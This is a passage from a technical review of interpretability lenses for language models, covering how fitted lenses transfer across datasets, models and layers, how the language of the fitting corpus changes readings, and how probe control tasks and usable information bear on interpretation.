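Raw perplexity is a poor guide to transfer because some text is harder to predict than other text. Suppose a lens fitted on dataset A has a cross-entropy of 2.5 nats on A and 3.4 on dataset B, while the model's own cross-entropy is 2.0 on A and 3.2 on B. The lens's perplexity rises from 12 to 30 between A and B, but its excess cross-entropy over the model falls from 0.5 nats to 0.2. By this measure, the lens is closer to the model on B than on the dataset it was fitted on.

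The excess isn't a complete answer either, since a lens has little to lose on text that the model itself predicts badly. A fairer comparison is with a lens of the same kind fitted on B. The transfer gap is the difference between the two lenses' losses on B:

$$\text{Gap}_{A\to B}=\mathcal L_B(\text{lens}_A)-\mathcal L_B(\text{lens}_B).$$

Suppose a lens fitted on another dataset has a loss of 3.4 nats on dataset B, and a lens fitted on B has a loss of 3.25. The gap is 0.15 nats. If the model's own loss on B is 3.2, decoding at this layer with the lens fitted on B adds 0.05, and using the transferred lens instead adds another 0.15. Subtracting one lens's loss from the other cancels the model's own loss, so a difficult dataset doesn't inflate the gap.

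With several datasets, the losses form a matrix that has one row for each fitting set and one column for each test set. The numbers below are invented losses at a single layer, in nats per token. The last two rows give the loss from predicting with only each dataset's own token frequencies and the loss of the full model.

| Lens fitted on | Tested on web pages | Tested on code | Tested on dialogue |
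|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 3.0 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Code | 3.9 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
| Dialogue | 3.3 | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Frequency guess | 7.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Full model | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

Lenses should be compared within a column, where they are evaluated on the same dataset. On code, the web lens is 0.8 nats worse than the lens fitted on code, even though it scores better on code (2.6) than on web pages (3.0). On web pages, the code lens is 0.9 nats worse than the web lens. These two gaps need not match in general.

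A gap of 0.8 nats matters more where lenses gain little over a frequency guess than where they gain a lot. Dividing by that gain gives the share of it that survives the transfer:

$$\text{Retained}_{A\to B}=\frac{\mathcal L_B(\text{frequency guess})-\mathcal L_B(\text{lens}_A)}{\mathcal L_B(\text{frequency guess})-\mathcal L_B(\text{lens}_B)}.$$

The share of the gain retained from web pages to code is $(5.8-2.6)/(5.8-1.8)$, or 80%. From dialogue to web pages it is 93%. The logit lens would be too weak a baseline because it can score worse than a uniform guess, which would make almost any fitted lens appear to retain most of its gain.

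The definition assumes that the lens fitted on B is a good one. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) gives an example where the corresponding assumption fails, using a probe that reads a signal of output quality from hidden states instead of scores over the vocabulary. The probe was fitted on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then applied to C4, a collection of web pages. It kept 45 to 75% of its WikiText signal across seven models, and on six of them it beat a probe fitted on C4 itself. On Mistral 7B, the transferred probe had a partial correlation of 0.155 with its target, compared with −0.010 for the probe fitted on C4. A gap defined in terms of loss would be negative in such a case, and it would reflect the failed fit on C4 more than the quality of the transfer.

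### What small and large gaps show

A small gap is evidence that the lens did not rely on anything peculiar to A. The comparison tests only the ways in which A and B differ, so a small gap between two collections of English web pages is little evidence that the lens would transfer to code or Chinese. A small gap also doesn't show that the lens decodes the state well. A lens that ignored the state and always returned average English word frequencies would transfer almost perfectly between English corpora. The absolute loss on B should therefore be reported with the gap.

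Real lenses come close to this case in early layers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues removed the constant vector from their tuned lens and compared it with the logit lens again. The divergence between the two fell to nearly zero over roughly the first third of the layers. The fitted matrix was effectively the identity there, so the tuned lens's advantage came from the constant, which is the same for every input. In these layers, a transfer test mostly measures whether that constant suits the new text.

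A large gap shows only that this map doesn't suit B. The layer may still contain the information, and the lens's readings on A may still be correct. Two further fits help find the cause.

One is to keep the transferred matrix and refit only the constant vector on B. Write $M_A$ and $b_A$ for the matrix and constant fitted on A, and $b^*$ for the best constant on B given $M_A$. The gap then splits into two parts:

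$$\underbrace{\mathcal L_B(M_A,b_A)-\mathcal L_B(M_A,b^*)}_{\text{constant}}\;+\;\underbrace{\mathcal L_B(M_A,b^*)-\mathcal L_B(M_B,b_B)}_{\text{matrix}}.$$

Suppose refitting the constant lowers the web lens's loss on code from 2.6 to 2.0 nats. Then the constant caused 0.6 of the 0.8-nat gap, probably because code has different common tokens, and the matrix caused the other 0.2. At a width of 4,096, the constant has 4,096 entries and the matrix has 16.8 million, so refitting the constant alone needs far less text.

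The other is to fit a single lens on A and B together. If it scores 3.05 on web pages and 1.85 on code, one map works for both, and the original web lens was fitted on too little code. If it scores 3.4 and 2.2, no single affine map is best for both, and fitting on more varied text won't remove the problem.

### Lenses fitted on school science questions

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2025) directly tested transfer between question sets in *SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models*, the revised version of the SPADE paper. They fitted a tuned lens on ARC's school science questions and applied it unchanged to BoolQ's yes/no questions and HeadQA's healthcare questions. The table compares the tuned lens's accuracy with that of SimLens, which runs the model's remaining layers on two tokens, and with that of two other decoders. All scores are for LLaMA-7B, and dashes mark results that the paper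 shows only as curves.

| Decoder | ARC | BoolQ | HeadQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned lens, fitted on ARC | 70.60% | 52.63% | 42.92% |
| Linear SimLens | 70.91% | 84.59% | – |
| SimLens (nothing fitted) | 70.6% | 84.86% | 43.58% |
| Logit lens (nothing fitted) | – | 83.94% | – |

The tuned lens's BoolQ score is worse than it looks, because always answering "yes" would score about 62%. The tuned lens also scores 31 points below the logit lens. In the original method, a tuned lens starts training as an exact copy of the logit lens. If Ma and colleagues started theirs the same way, fitting it on ARC lowered its BoolQ score by those 31 points.

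On HeadQA, the tuned lens was 0.66 points behind SimLens. This difference is too small to support Ma and colleagues' interpretation of both results as signs that the tuned lens transfers less stably. With 3,000 questions, each score would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. The HeadQA result is better evidence of successful transfer, since a lens fitted on school science scored about as well on healthcare questions as SimLens, which needs no fitting.

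The difference between the two datasets suggests that the lens learned ARC's answer format. ARC and HeadQA are both multiple-choice tests, while BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions. At the end of an ARC prompt, the model puts nearly all its probability on a few option labels, so a lens fitted there can lower its loss by raising the probability of those labels on every input. On a BoolQ question, it may then rank "A" first even if it still scores "yes" above "no". Full-vocabulary scoring, which the paper's main tests appear to use, counts that as an error. Candidate scoring, which would compare only "yes" and "no" here, would show whether the lens fails to decode the answer itself or only its format.

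Scarce data makes this kind of learning more likely. LLaMA-7B has a width of 4,096, so each layer's matrix has about 16.8 million entries. ARC has a few thousand questions for fitting them, while the original recipe used about 65 million tokens of general text. Each ARC question also provides less to learn from than a typical token of running text. If nearly all of the model's probability is on four labels, the target amounts to about three independent numbers.

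Gradient descent suggests what happens to the rest of the matrix. For one state $h$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix is

$$\nabla_M \mathcal L = g\,h^\top,$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the map's output. Each step therefore changes only how the matrix acts along the directions of the fitting states. With 3,000 states, plain gradient descent leaves at least 1,096 of the 4,096 dimensions as they were at the start (apart from any weight decay). The true number is probably much larger because the ends of similar prompts have similar states. A BoolQ state can lie partly in those untouched dimensions, where the lens acts like the logit lens, and partly in the ones that fitting adapted to ARC.

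The number of parameters can't be the whole explanation, however. Linear SimLens fits a matrix of the same size, and it scored 84.59% on BoolQ. It differs most obviously in its training target, which is SimLens's output rather than the model's, and in apparently having no constant vector. For their cross-entropy curves, Ma and colleagues report training it once on ARC and applying it to the other datasets, but they don't say explicitly whether the accuracy score uses the same map. The contrast would be striking if it does, but if the map was fitted on BoolQ, the comparison is between a lens tested on its own dataset and a transferred one.

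The model may also have changed along with the dataset. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned the models with LoRA, but they don't state whether they used the same LoRA weights for every dataset or separate weights for each. If the weights were separate, the ARC lens was decoding a different model's hidden states when applied to BoolQ, which could account for some of its 31-point deficit. The logit lens would not be affected in the same way because it has no components fitted to the ARC model.

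The paper reports no accuracy for a tuned lens fitted on BoolQ, so the transfer gap is unknown. A lens fitted on general text would also be a useful comparison, because researchers normally fit tuned lenses that way. The experiment is good evidence that fitting a tuned lens on one narrow question format is risky, but weak evidence about tuned lenses in general.

The same caution applies to the results on WikiText-103, a larger version of WikiText. Ma and colleagues applied the ARC-fitted lenses to it and plotted cross-entropy by layer. SimLens had the lowest cross-entropy at most layers, and Linear SimLens remained competitive. But the tuned lens had been fitted on exam questions and was tested on encyclopedia articles. The original recipe would have fitted it on ordinary prose.

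Linear SimLens was also tested as a way to decide when to stop the computation on a new dataset. Maps fitted on ARC kept a favourable balance of speed and accuracy on BoolQ and HeadQA, and a map fitted on BoolQ did so on ARC. This is an easier test than decoding an answer, because SimLens supplies the answer and the fitted map's entropy is only used to decide when to stop. LLaMA-7B was most accurate with an entropy threshold of 3.8 on ARC, 7.4 on BoolQ and 1.2 on HeadQA. A new dataset would therefore need a new threshold even if the map transferred well.

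### From a base model to its fine-tuned version

Belrose and colleagues tested transfer between models instead of between tasks. They fitted one tuned lens for LLaMA 13B and another for Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA. They fitted both lenses on text from RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's training data. To transfer the LLaMA lens, they copied its affine maps to Vicuna and decoded with Vicuna's own unembedding. They measured each lens's KL divergence from Vicuna's final output on RedPajama and on dialogues that Anthropic collected to train helpful and harmless assistants.

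On RedPajama, the transferred lens was at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's output than the lens fitted on Vicuna. On the dialogues, the two lenses did not differ significantly. The transferred lens also did substantially better than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning barely affects the representations the tuned lens uses.

At about four bytes per token, a gap of 0.3 bits per byte is 1.2 bits or 0.83 nats per token. That is more than the average divergence of 0.54 nats that Pettyjohn and colleagues found for a full-matrix tuned lens on GPT-2 Small. Since 0.3 is the worst case over the layers, most layers must have transferred better, but someone who wants exact probabilities from the worst layer has good reason to refit the lens.

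The difference appeared on general text but not on dialogue, even though Vicuna was fine-tuned on dialogue. One likely reason is that the Vicuna lens had an advantage on RedPajama because it was fitted on both that model and that kind of text. Neither lens was fitted on dialogue. Their similar results there show that the LLaMA lens was about as good as the Vicuna lens, but both could still be worse than a lens fitted on dialogue. The experiment is therefore a good measure of transfer between models, but it leaves transfer from web text to chat largely untested.

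*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) relies on this kind of transfer. It uses a Jacobian lens fitted on the base version of Olmo-3-7B and applies it, without refitting, to the base model and to three later checkpoints, taken after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training and at the end of post-training. Using the same lens ensures that differences between the readings don't come from differences in fitting. But if post-training changed a layer's coordinates, a concept could drop in the lens's ranking while remaining just as strong in the state.

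Refitting the lens on the last checkpoint would distinguish these cases. If the concept still ranks low in the new lens, the state has probably lost it, but if it ranks high again, the old lens was out of date. Refitting would take little compute, because the base lens needed only 616 sequences of 128 tokens, or about 79,000 tokens. The Vicuna result makes a large change of coordinates less likely, but it concerns a different kind of lens and a single fine-tuned model.

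### From one layer to another

A lens can also transfer between layers of one model. Belrose and colleagues used the map fitted at each layer of Pythia 12B to decode every other layer. Loss usually rose only modestly on nearby layers, and it rose more between layers with less similar covariances (the rank correlation of −0.78 mentioned earlier). We would expect this if fitting recovers coordinates that drift gradually with depth. The experiment used the same kind of text throughout, so it doesn't test whether the maps would work on other datasets.

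Their transfer penalty differs from the transfer gap in its baseline. It subtracts the lens's loss at the layer where they fitted it, not the loss of a lens fitted at the new layer:

$$\text{Penalty}_{\ell\to m}=\mathcal L_m(\text{lens}_\ell)-\mathcal L_\ell(\text{lens}_\ell).$$

The choice of baseline matters because later layers are easier to decode. Suppose a lens fitted at layer 10 has a loss of 4.0 nats at that layer and 3.8 at layer 20, while a lens fitted at layer 20 has a loss of 3.0 nats at that layer and 4.8 at layer 10. Each transferred lens is 0.8 nats worse than the lens fitted at the layer being decoded. If the penalty is instead measured against each lens's loss on its own layer, it is −0.2 nats for the layer-10 lens and 1.8 nats for the layer-20 lens.

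As noted earlier, maps transferred worse from layers with the two outlier dimensions to layers without them than in the opposite direction. The layers without them are the earliest ones, so every such transfer is to an earlier layer, where the penalty is higher by construction. The outlier dimensions may still contribute, since a map adapted to two very large coordinates could perform poorly when they are missing. Subtracting the loss of the lens fitted at the target layer would show how much of the asymmetry remains.

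### How much text, and how varied

The amount of text a lens needs depends on how it is fitted. The tuned lens learns its matrix from the model's outputs, while the Jacobian lens computes its matrix directly from derivatives. A single prompt already gives a full set of these derivatives, and further prompts only average out what is specific to each one. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens by default, about 1/500 of the text used for the tuned lens.

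They then varied the number of sequences from 1 to 1,000. With only 10, the Jacobian lens already recovered unspoken intermediate concepts better than the logit and tuned lenses did, and more data helped only modestly. If the prompts are independent, going from 10 to 1,000 cuts the random error in an average by a factor of ten, so the small improvement suggests that this error was already minor for their purposes with 10 prompts. Some prompts have extreme derivatives, which could dominate an average, but taking the median across prompts gave fairly similar results.

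*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) repeats part of this test on Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, using a related lens fitted on 1, 5, 10, 100 and 1,000 prompts. It compares how the lens's token directions are arranged at different layers. A broad division between early and late layers appears with a single prompt, and by 100 prompts the pattern closely resembles the one from 1,000. However, the similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, doesn't change when all the directions at a layer are rotated together, and the paper applies it only between layers of the same fit. Two fits could therefore produce the same pattern and still rank different tokens first for the same state.

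Gurnee and colleagues tried restricting the corpus used for fitting, leaving out the first few tokens of each sequence, and leaving out positions just before punctuation and similar tokens. None of these gave a meaningful improvement over generic text. *Do correct answers have stable latent knowledge support?* (2026) computes a score for each answer from Jacobian-lens readings and recomputes it with lenses fitted on other corpora. The rank correlations with the original scores were between 0.964 and 0.990. This suggests that the ranking of answers depends little on the corpus, but it doesn't establish that the readings themselves were stable, because the rank correlation would still be 1 if a new corpus halved every score.

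The usual precaution for tuned lenses is to fit them on a broad mixture of text. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* uses text from six sources and argues that this variety makes a lens more likely to capture structure that isn't specific to one kind of text. The argument is reasonable, but the held-out text comes from the same mixture. A stronger test with the same data would be to fit the lens on five sources, score it on the sixth, and compare the result with that of a lens fitted on all six.

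The proportions of a mixture matter as well as the number of sources. Fitting minimises the average loss over all tokens, so a source that supplies 1% of the tokens has 1% of the weight. If the best maps for two sources differ, the fitted map will be close to the best map for the larger source. Someone who plans to use the lens mostly on code should therefore give code a large share of the fitting text, or fit a separate lens on it.

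Fitting a lens on a narrow dataset is acceptable if researchers use it only on similar data. For example, a lens fitted on yes-or-no questions and used only on such questions has little need to decode prose. Problems arise when the fitting text influences which tokens a lens returns and researchers treat those tokens as evidence about the model. In *Sparse Readout Prism*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) found that lenses fitted on English and on Chinese text can return different top tokens for the same hidden state.

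## How the fitting text changes the reading of the same state

A transfer gap measures how much accuracy a lens loses on new text, but not whether a particular reading would change if the lens were fitted on a different corpus. A stricter test decodes the same hidden state with two lenses of the same kind, fitted on different corpora, and compares their top tokens. The model's computation is the same in both cases, so any difference comes from the fitting. He et al. call this dependence corpus conditionality and found that it can determine the language of the words a lens returns.

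### One state, two lenses

Let $t_A(h)$ be the top token that a lens fitted on corpus $A$ returns for state $h$. Over $N$ states, two lenses disagree at a rate of

$$D(A,B)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\big[t_A(h_i)\neq t_B(h_i)\big].$$

He and colleagues measured how the fitting text changes the reading of the same state in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B. They fitted each Jacobian lens on 100 or 300 C4 texts in one language and kept the rest of the procedure the same. They then decoded the states at the end of 80 to 90 prompts, at four layers of each model. The prompts asked for antonyms, missing words, facts and translations.

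One prompt stated in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and asked for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the lens fitted on English returned "London", while the lens fitted on Chinese returned "伦敦" (London).

Such disagreements were common and not specific to the Jacobian lens. The team also fitted lenses by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights to the least-squares fit of Yom Din and colleagues.

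| Model and lens | Fitting texts compared | Prompts with different top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral, Jacobian | English and Chinese | 64–100%, depending on the layer |
| Ministral, Jacobian | two samples of the same language | 1–10% |
| Qwen, Jacobian | English and German | up to 87% |
| Qwen, ridge | English and Chinese | up to 94% |

The first version of the paper, which tested only Qwen, counted scripts instead of tokens for the English–Chinese pair. On 39 of 80 prompts, the English lens returned mostly Latin letters and the Chinese lens mostly Chinese characters. This happened on nine of ten factual questions in Chinese, but on none of ten translations from Chinese into English and none of twelve control prompts whose answers were digits or proper nouns that look the same in both languages.

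### Why the same-language refit matters

An English and a Chinese lens could disagree often even if the language of the corpus made no difference. Any lens fitted on a finite sample contains some random error, and a small error can change the top token when two candidates are nearly tied. If "big" scores 10.1 and "large" scores 10.0, a refit that shifts each score by 0.1 can reverse their order. Two English lenses fitted on different samples might therefore disagree often too.

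Refitting on another sample of text in the same language measures the sampling error directly. On Ministral, this changed the top token on at most 10% of prompts, while refitting on a different language changed it on at least 64%, a difference too large for sampling error to explain.

The first version of the paper had a weaker argument against sampling error as the explanation. When He and colleagues increased the fitting text from 100 to 300 prompts, disagreement fell from 39 to 33 prompts out of 80 for English and Chinese, but rose from 73 to 76 out of 90 for English and German. They argued that if random error were the cause, both counts would have fallen. But tripling a sample of independent texts reduces the error in an average by only about 42%, and changes of six and three prompts are too small to show much.

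The Chinese and English web pages used for the refits also differ in subject matter and type of site, which could explain part of the effect. Language is still the most likely cause, because the readings tend to be in the language of the fitting text.

### How a corpus can determine the language

A simplified model shows how this can happen even if the state itself favours neither language. Suppose a state contains the concept of largeness with strength $c$, together with a variable $g$ that is 1 in Chinese text and 0 in English text. The later layers express the concept in the language of the text:

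$$h_L=c\,\big[g\,u_{\text{zh}}+(1-g)\,u_{\text{en}}\big],$$

where $u_{\text{zh}}$ raises the score of "大" (large) and $u_{\text{en}}$ raises the score of "large". The Jacobian lens averages the derivative of $h_L$ over its corpus. If a share $\pi$ of the corpus is Chinese, the average derivative with respect to $c$ is

$$\pi\,u_{\text{zh}}+(1-\pi)\,u_{\text{en}}.$$

A lens fitted on English text ($\pi=0$) decodes the concept as "large" even when the state comes from a Chinese sentence, while one fitted on Chinese text ($\pi=1$) decodes it as "大". If the corpus is 90% English, the concept adds nine times as much to the score of "large" as to that of "大".

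The state contains the language of the text, in $g$, but the lens can barely use it. The derivative with respect to $g$ is $c\,(u_{\text{zh}}-u_{\text{en}})$, and its average is close to zero because most text has nothing to do with largeness. The later layers multiply the concept and the language, which a single fixed matrix can't do. A regression fitted on an English corpus has a similar problem, since the concept appears there only with English words.

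### Different words, same feature

"London" and "伦敦" mean the same thing, so a disagreement between top tokens may be only a matter of wording. To check this, He and colleagues broke token scores down into features that several tokens share. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each vector from a few entries in a learned dictionary, on the rows of the unembedding. The row for token $v$ becomes

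$$w_v=\mu+\sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i+r_v,$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, the $d_i$ are feature directions, most of the coefficients $z_{v,i}$ are zero, and $r_v$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. If the lens passes the vector $\tilde h$ to the unembedding, feature $i$ adds $z_{v,i}\,(\tilde h\cdot d_i)$ to the token's score. The feature with the largest contribution, positive or negative, is the dominant one. In the London example, the same feature dominated both scores. It supplied 75% of the total feature contribution to "London" and 63% of the total for the Chinese name.

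When their top tokens differed, the two lenses had the same dominant feature in 44% of cases on Qwen and about 60% on Ministral. In those cases, the lenses probably decoded the same concept into different tokens. The first version of the paper reported a much higher figure for Qwen, 77 of 80 prompts, but that count required a match at only two of the four layers and included prompts on which both lenses returned the same token.

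In the remaining cases, either the lenses differed in more than wording or the dictionary failed to identify what the tokens shared. The dictionaries are far from exact. On Qwen3.5-9B, the reconstruction gave the right sign and an error below 50% for 81% of the score differences tested. On the smaller Qwen3.5-2B, dictionaries trained from different random seeds contained quite different directions, so the features also depend on the training run. The dictionary is fitted to the model's weights, but one term in its training loss uses states from English text, so it isn't a completely neutral reference.

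### The case that models think in English

The best-known evidence that models work internally in English comes from the logit lens. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) studied the Llama-2 models, whose training data was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. The prompts had one obvious next word. One, for example, asked for the Chinese translation of the French "fleur". The right answer is "花", and the English word "flower" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

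In the first half of the layers, neither word had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability then rose sharply around the middle of the network, and the Chinese word became more probable only near the end. The pattern held for models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and also when the answer was in German, French or Russian. The English word's rise is hard to explain by the prompt or the output, since the word has no role in either.

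In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) applied the same lens to more than single-word tasks. They used it on Llama as it generated an ordinary French passage about a boat on a lake, and built a set of prompts in English, Dutch, French, German and Mandarin.

Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens instead. According to He and colleagues, they obtained English words from the intermediate states of a Chinese prompt and took this as evidence that the computation happens in English. The prompt asked for the opposite of "小" (small). When He and colleagues gave it to Qwen3.5-9B, the two Jacobian lenses returned these top tokens:

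| Layer | Lens fitted on English | Lens fitted on Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | large (40%) | 大的 (36%) |
| 26 | large (26%) | 大的 (73%) |
| 29 | big (58%) | 大 (93%) |
| Final | 大 (98%) | 大 (98%) |

The token "大的" is a form of "大" and also means "large". Under the English lens, the model appears to find the answer in English and translate it at the end, while under the Chinese lens it appears to stay in Chinese throughout. Both lenses decode the same states, so we can't tell from either set of tokens which language the model computed in.

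The Chinese lens also returned mostly Chinese characters on seven of ten English sentences with a missing word. Someone using only that lens could conclude, by the same reasoning, that Qwen thinks in Chinese when it completes English sentences.

Gurnee and colleagues report that their qualitative results also hold when they freeze the model's attention patterns or count only effects on the current token. These checks don't address the problem. Adding more text from the same mixture doesn't either, because the same language would still dominate the average.

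### What the finding leaves standing

The logit lens isn't fitted to any text, so the choice of fitting text can't explain the English words that Wendler and colleagues found with it. They had rejected the tuned lens because training it to match the final, non-English prediction would "optimize away" any intermediate English stage.

Unfitted readings have a different weakness, which He and colleagues point out. If "flower" and "花" share a feature, the word with the larger coefficient on that feature tends to rank higher, even if the state contains only the concept. Suppose the coefficients are 1.2 and 1.0 for the English and Chinese words, and the state's strength along the feature is 10. The scores are then 12 and 10, and softmax gives the English word about 7.4 times the probability of the Chinese one. Such sharing appears to be common. In one lens on Qwen, a single feature supported both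 the English and the Chinese word on just over 60 of 80 prompts.

Wendler and colleagues measured how closely Llama-2-70B's states line up with the unembedding rows, relative to how closely the rows line up with each other. This figure stayed at around 20% until layer 70, then rose to 30% as the prediction switched from English to Chinese. Much of a middle-layer state therefore lies in directions that barely affect the token scores. They proposed that the model works with abstract concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages, because it saw so much English in training. This claim is unaffected if the reading of a state depends on the fitting text, but it is weaker than the claim that the model translates into English and back.

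If the bias comes from training, a model trained on other languages should show a different one. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) tested this by applying the logit lens to three kinds of model: those trained mostly on English, English-based models given further training in a second language, and models trained from scratch on mostly non-English text. *The Latin Substrate* (Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as showing that Japanese models alternate between English and Japanese, depending on the target language. A logit-lens example in *Sparse Readout Prism* fits this pattern. While Qwen3.5-2B read the English line "It was the best of times, it was the worst of times", the lens returned the Chinese word for "worst" at one middle layer. The logit lens involves no fitting, so these differences come from the models, though they could still reflect the unembedding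 rows more than the states.

A fitted lens can still provide some evidence if its reading stays the same when it is fitted on a different corpus. He and colleagues used three lenses to decode the states of a German prompt asking for the opposite of "klein" (small). At layer 24, the German lens returned the correct answer, "groß", while the English and Chinese lenses returned "large". At layer 26, all three returned "large". This suggests that the tendency toward English at that layer comes from Qwen rather than from the fitting text, although this is only one prompt and the German and Chinese corpora contained some English.

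Interventions avoid the ranking problem because they test what changes the model's output. Dumas and colleagues (2025), cited by He and colleagues, replaced states inside the model and found concept representations that don't depend on language.

Gurgurov and colleagues used interventions to study what determines the script Llama-3.1-8B writes in. They averaged the model's states over sentences in their native script and over the same sentences in Latin letters, then added the difference between the averages to every layer. This could switch the script of the answer while largely preserving its meaning. They also gave the model Hindi prompts in Latin letters and replaced the outputs of five attention heads, mostly in late layers, with those from the native-script version. When they did this throughout the answer, the model always wrote in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi. Replacing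 random heads did not have this effect.

These experiments don't use a fitted lens, so the choice of fitting text doesn't affect their results. They are good evidence that a model can set the script of its output separately from the content, but weaker evidence that Latin script has a privileged role inside the model, because controlling the script of an answer doesn't show which script, if any, the earlier states resembled.

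### Whether perplexity would have revealed the problem

Measuring perplexity on held-out text from the fitting corpus would not have revealed the problem, because that text includes almost no cases where the state's language differs from the corpus's.

A ridge lens can do well on the language it was fitted on and still give readings that depend on that language. In the first version of *Sparse Readout Prism*, the English lens explained between 46% and 92% of the variance in held-out English final states, depending on the layer, and the Chinese lens explained between 46% and 86% for Chinese. But on nine of ten prompts that asked for a translation from English into Chinese, the English lens returned Latin letters and the Chinese lens returned Chinese characters.

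Scoring each lens on the other language would probably show a transfer gap. On the Chinese antonym prompt at layer 29, the Chinese lens gives the model's final answer a probability of 93%, a loss of 0.07 nats. The English lens gives 58% to "big", so the model's final answer gets at most 42%, a loss of at least 0.87 nats. Such scores would show researchers that the English lens predicts Chinese text badly.

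Choosing the lens with the lower loss wouldn't show which language the model used. If Qwen did pass through an English stage on the way to "大", a lens that skipped that stage and returned "大" early would have the lower loss. Wendler and colleagues raised the same objection to the tuned lens. A direct check is to fit a second lens on another language, refit the first on a new sample of its own language, and compare all three on the states under study. With the Jacobian lens, each fit can take as few as 100 texts.

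## Whether the decoder reads the answer or works it out

A decoder can add the results of its own computation to a reading, as well as information from the text it was fitted on. Suppose a state contains only "France" and the fact that the prompt asks for a capital. A decoder that can look up capitals will return "Paris" and score as well as if the layer had already found the answer. A decoder that can compute more therefore scores better, but we learn less about the layer from its score.

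### Control tasks

This problem first arose with probes, which are classifiers trained to predict a labelled property, such as a word's part of speech, from hidden states. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can learn by itself. They gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed, random part-of-speech tag, so that "dog" might always count as a preposition, and trained a probe to predict these tags. Because the tags are random, the probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

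They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, an older language model built from recurrent networks.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Adding a large hidden layer to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and by 21.6 points on the random ones, so the extra capacity helped almost only with memorising.

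But control accuracy also depends on the state being probed, because a probe can memorise a tag for "dog" only if the state shows that the word is "dog". On ELMo's second layer, the linear probe's accuracy on random tags fell to 65.2%, probably because word identity is harder to extract there. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a similar objection. Its method, which uses a prompt to make the language model do the labelling, scored 74.48% on random tags. It was the least selective method in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

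Control tasks can also test for shortcuts other than word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a state from a written chain of reasoning will succeed. Success is more common for states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well by recognising the position. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 real probes had a higher AUROC (the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure) than their controls, by an average of 0.284 on LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

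A control task for a lens could assign each vocabulary token a random successor and fit the lens to predict that successor. If an affine map learned these pairs well at some layer, much of its ordinary score there might also come from memorised pairs.

### Information that a limited decoder can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, made the choice of decoder part of the definition of information. Let $\mathcal V$ be the family of decoders one allows. Then

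$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\ \mathbb E\big[-\log f[X](Y)\big],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

The first quantity is the lowest cross-entropy that any decoder in the family can reach when predicting $Y$ from $X$. The second, the usable information, is the improvement over the best prediction made without seeing $X$. For a lens predicting the next token, this is roughly its gain over guessing from token frequencies alone.

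Suppose a state stores two independent coin flips in separate coordinates, and the answer is "yes" exactly when they differ. An affine decoder followed by softmax can do no better than an even guess, so it gets 0 bits of usable information from the state. A decoder with a hidden layer can always get the answer right, so it gets 1 bit. If the model's next layer compares the flips and stores the result in a new coordinate, the affine decoder can also get 1 bit.

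Processing a state can't add ordinary information, but it can add usable information by putting the answer into a form that a simple decoder can read. Xu and colleagues give the example of decrypting an intercepted message.

A larger family of decoders never has a higher minimum loss:

$$\mathcal V\subseteq\mathcal U\ \Rightarrow\ H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)\ge H_{\mathcal U}(Y\mid X).$$

Success with a weak decoder is strong evidence that information is present in a simple form, but failure is poor evidence that it is absent. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studies function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its states, and asks whether they contain the answer in rotated coordinates. Its tuned lens has a diagonal matrix, which can rescale coordinates but not rotate them. The lens's largest improvement over the logit lens raised the share of decoded tokens matching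 the correct output from 3.4% to 5.3%. A diagonal lens would miss a rotated answer even if it were there, so this is a weaker negative result than the failure of a lens that can rotate, not a stronger one as the paper claims.

### What the tuned lens still works out

Belrose and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang's problem as a reason for training the tuned lens, an affine map, to match the model's output rather than the true next token. But the lens can still learn to produce results that the model computes only in later layers, as in the earlier example of turning "spider" into "eight".

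Least squares shows why. Write $R_\ell=h_L-h_\ell$ for everything that the later layers add. The best affine map from $h_\ell$ to $h_L$ has the matrix

$$A^*=\text{Cov}(h_L,h_\ell)\,\text{Cov}(h_\ell)^{-1}=I+\text{Cov}(R_\ell,h_\ell)\,\text{Cov}(h_\ell)^{-1}.$$

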